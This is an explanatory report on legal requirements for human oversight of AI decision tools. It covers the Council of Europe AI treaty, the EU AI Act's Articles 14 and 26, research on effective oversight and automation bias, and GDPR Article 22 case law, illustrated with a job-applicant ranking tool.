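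An explanatory report can belong to the "context" if government experts prepared it and no party contested it. The AI treaty's report seems to meet both conditions, but its drafters state at the start that it is not "an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty. By contrast, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed the explanatory report on the 2018 update to the Council's data protection convention, so that report counts as context.

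Amoroso concludes that the AI treaty's explanatory report is supplementary material, which can help to explain the vague wording of Article 15. Human oversight is the only example of a safeguard that the drafters gave in the report. But they wrote "should", so Amoroso considers human oversight the preferred way to comply, not a mandatory one. Stoyanova would also allow the report to count as context, which gives it slightly more weight but does not make human oversight mandatory.

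This part of Amoroso's argument is convincing, and the drafting history makes it stronger. The published drafts are also preparatory work, so a lawyer who relies on paragraph 103 under Article 32 must consider them too. They show that the negotiators considered a right to human review and decided against it.

### A duty from human rights law

Amoroso then argues that states may owe human oversight anyway, because of their "positive obligations". These are duties to act to protect people's rights, beyond simply not violating them. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must have effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights, traditionally in cases about hazardous industry or environmental threats. Amoroso applies this reasoning to AI:

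1. An AI system that takes or substantially informs decisions about people's rights is a foreseeable source of harm. It can misread context, invent information or give a badly wrong answer after a small change to its input.
2. People also make mistakes, but different ones, because they understand what a decision means while AI systems only detect statistical patterns. A person can therefore catch errors that the system cannot.
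3. Technical safeguards, such as an AI system that checks itself, cannot replace this human judgement.
4. States must take the most efficient general measures against the risk, so they must require human oversight.

The negotiators' deliberate deletion seems to count heavily against this conclusion, because governments that refused even to call human oversight important are unlikely to have believed that they already had to provide it. The Council's 2020 study had also described human oversight as a gap in the law, but the gap was the lack of an *explicit* guarantee, which leaves room for an implied duty.

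But the deletion affects only the AI treaty, and the duty Amoroso describes comes from other treaties, mainly the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 21 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) preserves the rights and obligations that states have under other agreements. The drafters say they did not intend to create new human rights obligations or undermine existing ones. European governments cannot cancel a duty under one treaty by leaving it out of another. And if the United States was behind the deletion, the deletion is weak evidence of what European governments think the European Convention requires of them, because the United States is not a party to that convention.

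Amoroso holds that human oversight is mandatory under human rights law "and, by extension", under the Framework Convention, and points to its Article 16 on managing risks. The deletion is a stronger objection to the second claim than to the first, because accepting the second would mean inferring from general wording a duty that the negotiators removed when it was explicit. It is safer to conclude that European states may owe human oversight under the European Convention, and that the AI treaty neither adds to that duty nor reduces it. For countries such as Canada and Japan, the answer would depend on their own human rights commitments.

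Even under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state could have a duty to regulate AI without having to require human oversight. Stoyanova explains that a state that could have foreseen and prevented harm breaches its positive obligations only if the preventive measure would also have been reasonable, given other legitimate interests. States also have discretion over how they regulate. A government might argue that regular audits keep the employment agency's tool under control, and that having caseworkers review every ranking would delay help for all jobseekers. Amoroso would have to show that choosing audits over caseworker review was unreasonable as well as less protective. When Stoyanova wrote, the European Court had not decided a case about harm from an AI system. The closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

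Amoroso's claim that technical safeguards cannot replace people is also open to challenge. Amoroso cites research on AI systems' errors but no study that compares human checkers with automated ones. The claim may also not last, because a duty justified by people catching what machines miss weakens as automated checks improve. Amoroso partly accepts this by calling human oversight irreplaceable "at present".

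A state would also have to do more than require that a person be present. Amoroso notes that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of punishment for mistakes can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. The overseer needs the power to approve or override outputs while the system is in use, training in how it fails, and an employer that rewards people for questioning it. These conditions make the proposed duty more useful but harder to derive from general human rights law, because a government could claim that each one is its own choice to make.

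Stoyanova makes a narrower suggestion, that courts could use the treaty's principles of dignity and autonomy when they interpret existing human rights. In some contexts, those rights might include a right not to deal with an AI system or not to be subject to its decisions. This would not give everyone a human overseer, and no court has to accept it. But a right based on dignity would not depend on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, so more accurate AI would not weaken it.

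Amoroso's duty would also do little to reveal bias, since a caseworker who checks rankings one at a time cannot see a gap between men's and women's selection rates. The drafters list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, among the ways bias enters AI systems, so they recognised that a human check can let bias through. Bias detection tools and equality bodies, which the drafters name under Article 8, are better suited to finding such a gap, and Article 16 adds testing before first use "where appropriate". The treaty lets each state decide which of these methods to use.

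## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, the Act makes human oversight an explicit legal duty. Neither article applies yet. For new tools that rank job applicants, both will apply from 2 December 2027.

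The Act does not specify when oversight counts as "effective". Oversight by a recruiter who can override an AI system's rankings but has 400 of them to check each day might qualify under a lenient reading of the word but not a strict one.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1), as the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, covers a system's design and development, including "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The vendor of the ranking tool must therefore consider the recruiter's screen as well as the model. If the screen shows only a sorted list of names, the recruiter has little basis for disagreeing with the ranking. The overseers must also be natural persons, so a second AI system could help the recruiter by checking the first but could not replace the recruiter.

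Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore mostly a second line of defence, and the provider must still meet each of the other requirements. For example, a vendor that trained its tool on badly skewed hiring records could not excuse the data because the recruiter oversees the tool.

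The aim of oversight extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include misuse that results from predictable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even if the vendor's instructions describe the ranking as advice and tell recruiters to read every file, the vendor can foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top 50, so its oversight measures must address this.

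Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor of a recruitment tool might build in a warning that appears when a job application is unlike anything in the training data. It might also tell the employer to have a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected applications every week. The Act allows "either one or both" types of measure, which seems to let a vendor leave most of the work to its customers by assigning it in the instructions.

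Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do.

| Point | The overseer can | With the ranking tool, the recruiter can |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Learn that the tool reads foreign qualifications poorly, and notice when a shortlist looks odd |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep in mind the temptation to agree with a ranking because it is already there |
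| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | See that a score of 80 compares applicants and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move an applicant up, or set the ranking aside for one vacancy |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pause the tool before it rejects anyone else |

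Points (d) and (e) affect the design of hiring software. An output is hard to "reverse" if the tool emails a rejection within seconds, so the vendor may need to build in a delay. A robot arm reaches a "safe state" when it stops moving. For a ranking tool, a safe state presumably means that applications stay open and no deadlines pass while someone investigates.

The provider only has to "enable" these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", so it does not breach Article 14 just because a recruiter never overrides anything. Paragraph 4 also does not require a person to approve each output, so an employer could use human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a recruiter monitors the tool and steps in occasionally. Point (a) mentions anomalies, but nothing in the list expressly requires the provider to show the recruiter selection rates by sex or ethnic origin.

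Only Article 14(5) requires a human check before an output is used. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that merely countersigning the first person's conclusion is not enough.

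The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The police are not exempt without such a law, but the exception is available in fields where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The two-person rule does not cover the ranking tool, so one overseer can be enough even when a decision denies someone a job. The rule also does not cover an interview platform that compares an applicant's face with their passport photograph, because the Act treats this one-to-one comparison as biometric verification.

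### What the employer must do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). For the ranking tool, competence would include knowing what the vacant job involves, and training would cover the tool's typical mistakes. Authority means the recruiter can overrule the ranking, ideally without asking a manager each time.

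Support is the vaguest of the four requirements and may matter most. A recruiter who has to check 400 rankings in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, has 72 seconds for each. Even with excellent training and full authority, the recruiter could do little more than confirm the list. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, but if a proper check takes ten minutes, it would be hard to say that the recruiter has the "necessary support".

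Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer can decide whether to appoint one overseer or several, and whether to choose a recruiter or a personnel manager. However, Article 26(1) requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions call for a weekly sample of rejected applications, the employer cannot drop the sample to save money.

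The employer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool may endanger fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool for the time being and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The employer must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. The Act separately requires employers to inform workers' representatives, and some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Both duties are part of collective oversight.

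None of these duties falls on the recruiter personally. A recruiter who notices that the tool keeps marking down applicants from one school can override those rankings, but the employer has the duty to suspend the tool. Article 26 does not specify how the recruiter should report a suspicion to someone who can act on it.

### What makes oversight "effective"?

The EDPS's test of effective oversight is whether it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. This leaves a lot open, and researchers have tried to be more precise. The psychologist Markus Langer and the AI researcher Kevin Baum worked on all three of the main attempts, so these are not independent. The attempts still lead to different ways of judging an employer's arrangements.

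Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the employer routinely ignores.
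- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the risk, and about what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who wants to keep older applicants out would fail, however skilled.

The first three conditions are also enough to make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Employers tend to hold the recruiter responsible for bad decisions, but on this account that is fair only if they have given the recruiter real power and enough information.

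Whether the recruiter meets the conditions depends on the risk. The recruiter may meet all four for a CV that the tool has misread, but lack epistemic access to a gap between men's and women's selection rates. The conditions are also better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Whenever a recruiter misses a bad ranking, someone can say afterwards that the recruiter lacked knowledge or attention, but this does not help a regulator decide beforehand how much of either is enough.

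In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects faulty outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

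A person can detect an AI system's errors without achieving synergy, which means doing better together than either would alone. Suppose that, among a large group of applicants, the ranking tool alone would wrongly reject 100 qualified people and the recruiter alone would wrongly reject 90. Working with the tool, the recruiter accepts 30 of the 100 people it wrongly rejected but rejects 10 others whom it had rightly accepted. That leaves 80 wrong rejections, fewer than either would have made alone. If the recruiter had instead rejected 40 of the rightly accepted applicants, there would be 110 wrong rejections, more than the tool alone would have made, even though the recruiter caught the same 30 errors.

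Gaube and colleagues also doubt that one person can handle all the oversight. They propose at least three layers and apply them to a hypothetical hiring system that scores recorded video interviews. The system transcribes applicants' answers less accurately when the sound is poor, especially if English is not their first language, which may lower their scores.

In the real-time layer, a hiring manager sees a warning about audio quality and transcription errors and can ignore the score. In the systemic layer, a technician monitors fairness measures across groups of applicants and can stop the scoring module. In the compliance layer, officers decide whether the problems the others report are fairness problems, and can also stop the module. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly. They treat monitoring a system's performance as a separate task that an overseer may also have, so much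 of the technician's work would fall outside their definition.

When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the hiring example, they saw that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful for planning, but it is not evidence that three layers reduce harm, because the researchers filled in their template for hiring and three other fields without measuring whether anyone's oversight worked.

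*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways a regulator could check compliance: checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether a recruiter is adequately trained and has been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive, but an employer could pass one while its recruiters approve everything the system recommends.

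In an experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work and measure how many faulty outputs they catch and how accurately they override them. For example, an employer could slip 40 applications that the tool had wrongly ranked low into a recruiter's normal workload. If the recruiter caught 10, the detection rate would be 25%. The Act does not specify whether 25% is enough, and the result might not hold for another employer, another kind of job or the next version of the tool. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. They warn that without concrete standards, an employer could justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight.

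Of these approaches, judging by results fits the Act best, because Article 14(2) makes preventing or minimising risks the purpose of oversight, and the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. But the vendor has to comply before it sells the tool, when no employer has produced any results. The closest thing to evidence at that stage is an experiment with typical recruiters, and the conditions of Sterz and colleagues could help the vendor decide what to test. A checklist alone would confirm what the vendor had supplied but not whether anyone could use it.

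### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the drafting history to explain why it mentions no other. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and distrust software that is more accurate than they are.

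The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The word "effective" loses its meaning, they argue, if nobody checks whether the warning has made overseers more aware. In their view, awareness is meant to make over-reliance less common.

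The Act assigns this duty to the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But many causes of automation bias depend on the employer, which chooses the recruiter and controls workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They argue that if automation bias is serious enough for the Act to name it, the "competence, training and support" that the employer must ensure should include help against it. They describe this reading as plausible but not certain, because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

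Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that if awareness alone does not help, both the provider and the deployer must take proportionate measures that research supports. Each would be responsible for the causes it controls. Some of these measures would not raise awareness. For example, an employer could reduce the number of files per recruiter, and a vendor could slow the pace of decisions or simplify the task.

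This is a sensible way to share responsibility, but the text supports it less firmly for the vendor than for the employer. Article 14(1) requires a system that people *can* oversee effectively. A vendor could show that recruiters in its trials caught most of the errors, and argue that the employer undermined a sound design by giving each recruiter 400 files a day. The employer would find it harder to avoid responsibility, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" and does not limit it to awareness. If the same recruiters had also missed the errors in the vendor's trials, with plenty of time, the fault would lie mainly with the design.

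Any of this would be difficult to prove, because a single wrong decision rarely shows automation bias. A recruiter might have agreed with a bad ranking after careful thought. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the recruiters knew about the bias and how quickly they made each decision. Records showing that a recruiter approved 50 rankings in five minutes would be useful evidence, which is one reason to keep detailed logs.

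Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's limit, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably decide that the shortlist is fair. The provider's limit does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. If the overseer accepts the shortlist, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the decision resulted from automation bias or good judgement.

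Pushing too hard against automation bias can also do harm. A vendor that wants to protect itself could fill the screen with doubts about its own rankings, leading recruiters to overrule good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may accept this risk because it treats wrongly rejecting a machine's advice as less serious than wrongly following it. For an applicant who loses an interview, the two errors are probably about equally serious.

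They also identify a gap in the Act's coverage. Some systems in the listed fields are not classed as high-risk if the provider itself concludes that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only check an assessment that a person has already completed. Article 14 then does not apply, even though automation bias could lead that person to defer to the system's output. The gap is limited in hiring, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

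Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has its own test for whether a decision is "automated", so meeting Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not determine the answer.

### When the duties start to apply

In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's timeline.

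Some products will fall outside Article 14 even then. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's product list (Annex I), where only a few of the Act's articles apply, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text show. Article 14 is not one of them, so any oversight rules for AI in machinery will have to come through machinery law.

Older systems have a separate rule, which depends on whether public authorities use them.

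| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, other than those in Section B | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk system, private use | Only if someone substantially modifies it after the relevant date |
| Older high-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

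The exemption covers employers as well as vendors. The amended Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, refers to "operators" of older systems, and the Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. If a private employer starts using a ranking tool in November 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it, the employer may never have to give its overseers the training and support that Article 26(2) requires. A public employment agency with the same tool would have to comply by August 2030.

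This gives vendors a reason to sell before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards. The incentive to avoid changes is more worrying, since a vendor that discovers a serious fault might prefer a small repair to a redesign that would bring the tool under the Act. Regular updates will probably bring many tools under the Act anyway, but only when an update counts as a substantial modification.

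### The unfinished standard and the Commission's guidelines

A harmonised standard could specify some of what "effective" oversight requires. In December 2025, Spain's AESIA cited one draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité now lists a separate part for each and classes the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as under development. DIN, the German standards body, published this draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

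The draft's table of contents, which DIN also published, divides oversight measures into three kinds: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review could suit the ranking tool, because someone could study a month of rankings at once. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. One is titled "Testing for automation bias", and if it requires providers to test how overseers behave, they will have to do considerably more than put a warning in a manual.

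The standard may do less about the employer's side. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It has a section on measures for deployers, but under the Act the provider specifies those measures. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers. A standard written mainly for providers could refer to that research more easily than it could hold deployers responsible.

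To speed up the work, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that certain AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive public enquiry. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, employers could have it sooner, but with known objections unanswered. A finished standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

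There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, which was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). It offers guidance, and following it would not by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the Act.

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the Commission listed the lack of guidance among the problems that threatened the Act's implementation. It is unclear whether the Commission has completed any guidelines on Article 14 since then. AESIA's guide offers practical recommendations, but it is not binding and predates the Omnibus.

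### AI agents

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that produces one output at a time. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal and uses other software to do so. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for candidates, write to them, answer their questions and arrange interviews, taking dozens of actions an hour. If a recruiter had to approve each action, the employer would gain little from the agent. But if the recruiter checked only monthly totals, the agent might have stopped writing to a whole group of suitable people by the time of the check.

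*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight of agents must therefore begin before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", a set of rules, values and limits for the agent to work within, along with conditions under which it has to stop and ask. Afterwards, the person compares the agent's records and reasons with the agenda, then revises the agenda for next time. The recruiter might tell the agent to ignore career breaks and to ask before turning down anyone who meets the formal requirements.

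Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, so the agenda alone would not satisfy it. Baum and colleagues answer that each period of use includes setting the agenda and inspecting the results, and that people must still be able to intervene when one of the stop conditions arises. They match their design requirements to four of the five points in Article 14(4), leaving out point (b), on automation bias. An agent that explains its own choices well could make this bias worse, because a recruiter who reads 200 persuasive justifications may stop questioning them.

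Responsibility is again divided between the employer and the vendor. Writing the agenda could be the employer's duty under Article 26, while the vendor would have to build an agent that can follow an agenda and leave readable records. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing a detailed agenda could "substantially modify" the system. If so, the employer would become a provider under Article 25 and take on the vendor's duties as well, which would discourage employers from writing careful agendas.

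Baum and colleagues do not think current agents meet their requirements. They conclude that organisations should put off using a high-risk agent if effective oversight depends on this kind of preparation and the agent cannot yet support it. This follows from the Act's wording, because Article 14 has no exception for systems that are too fast or too complicated for people to oversee, though employers may resist the conclusion.

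## When does European data protection law require a human decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a human decision when the outcome would seriously affect someone and none of three exceptions applies. If an exception allows a fully automated decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to review it afterwards. Article 22 already covers tools that rank job applicants, while the AI Act's oversight duties for new tools of this kind do not start until December 2027.

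### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually has no legal effect, but it can be similarly significant, and Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

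Although the article uses the word "right", it applies even when people do not invoke it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, read the article as a general prohibition in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice later took the same view. An employer that lets a ranking tool reject applicants without human involvement therefore needs to qualify for an exception, even if no applicant complains.

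There are three exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In hiring, this is normally the employer.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

Employers are most likely to rely on the exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. The Working Party gave the example of a popular company that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and may need software to produce a shortlist. A company with 60 applications could hardly make the same argument, because a recruiter could read them all. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, since an applicant who fears being rejected is not really free to refuse.

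Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these safeguards for decisions that a law authorises, although Recital 71 recommends them for these decisions too. A decision under any of the exceptions may use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, only on narrower grounds and with further safeguards.

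This "human intervention" is a review that takes place after the software has decided, and the applicant has to ask for it. If a recruiter was genuinely involved from the start, the decision was not solely automated, so the applicant has no right to this review under Article 22. The right therefore depends on what counts as genuine involvement.

### Real involvement or a formality

The Working Party warned controllers that they could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. The Working Party also told controllers that, when they assess the risks of their data processing, they should record how far people are involved and at what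 stage.

Britain's data protection regulator added, in guidance written while British law had the same rule, that reviewers should weigh up the recommendation and consider other factors. A recruiter who sees only names and scores cannot do this, however senior they are.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the question in 2023, after Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic. (A separate EU directive now gives platform workers their own right to human review.)

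The EDPS took a broader view in 2025. Besides distinguishing "meaningful" oversight, which improves decisions, from "effective" oversight, which improves outcomes, it listed twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, in three groups:

- **The technology:** the system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **People working with the system:** automation does not influence their judgement; a decision is not automated if someone supervises it; operators have the authority to decide and the means to override; people and machines do better together; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
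- **The people themselves:** they know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to reduce the risks.

The assumption that human supervision makes a decision non-automated matters most for Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the EDPS, a decision is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This advice is not a legal interpretation, so an employer could reject it without necessarily breaking the GDPR.

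One of its examples comes from Poland, where public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks the authority that the Working Party requires, so the decision would probably count as solely automated under Article 22. An adviser who is only overworked is a harder case, because the Working Party's guidelines set no minimum time for a decision.

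### Human review of air passengers

The Court of Justice gave a detailed account of human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), though it did not decide the case under Article 22. The case concerned a 2016 EU directive under which airlines send passenger data to national units. These units automatically compare the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it on.

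The Court upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 individual review had shown at least five out of every six matches to be wrong. If the software flagged 600 passengers, reviewers would clear 500 or more. The Court therefore held that:

- states must have clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers;
- the units must set objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to a suspect, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination;
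- authorities must give the result of the human review priority over the automated result;
- the units may not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review.

The last restriction exists partly because such systems are opaque. If nobody can tell why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer has little to check, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the match in court.

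The high error rate shows that human review can correct many mistakes. But the reviewers could check a match against other records, for example to see whether the passenger was really the person in the database. Recruiters often can't make a comparable check, because no record shows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The error rate also doesn't count suspects whom the software missed, since reviewers see only the matches. A recruiter who checks only the shortlist will likewise miss any suitable applicants whom the software rejected.

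### When a score is the decision

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21) concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the person asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency cited trade secrecy and explained the method only in general terms. It added that its customers made the decisions.

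In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. Calculating the score was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the processing was automated.
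3. The score significantly affected the person because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, but had serious doubts that it did.

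In hiring, the judgment applies most directly to a testing company that scores applicants for many employers. If the employers reject nearly everyone who scores below 60, the testing company may be making the decision, even though a recruiter signs every rejection. An employer that runs a ranking tool itself is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the main question is whether the recruiter's involvement is meaningful.

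The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and the rate at which people follow a score is hard to interpret. A recruiter who agrees with a tool's rankings in 98% of cases may be approving everything without thought, or the tool may be right that often. To find out, a court would have to look at what the recruiter did when the rankings were wrong.

### What an applicant can find out

People cannot contest a decision effectively if they do not know how the software reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet was unfavourable.

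The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the tool would have shortlisted her with two more years of experience.

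If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

This right to an explanation is certain only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so an applicant may lose it if a recruiter was meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including recruitment tools, whether or not a person was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article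 86 does not entitle her to have the decision reconsidered. The right also depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so she may not be able to use it before December 2027.

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, known as Convention 108+ since its 2018 update, gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is mainly a right to be heard, although a human presumably has to consider those views. A state can make exceptions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. People can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. The update takes effect once 38 parties to the original convention have ratified it, and could then bind countries outside the EU.

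### The proposal to change Article 22

The EU is still negotiating the proposed amendment to Article 22 of the GDPR. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, one of two proposals that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 (Lubasz, Araszkiewicz and Augustyn, 2026, *Analysis of Selected Aspects of the Draft Legislative Package*). The other, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is already law.

The European Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under one of the three exceptions. This would change the emphasis more than the substance, because the same exceptions would apply and the right to human intervention would remain.

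The change to the contract exception is more important, because an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The company with 60 applications could then argue that it needed software to draw up its shortlist, even though a recruiter had time to read them. Under the proposed recital, a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one, but the recital does not include a comparison with a recruiter.

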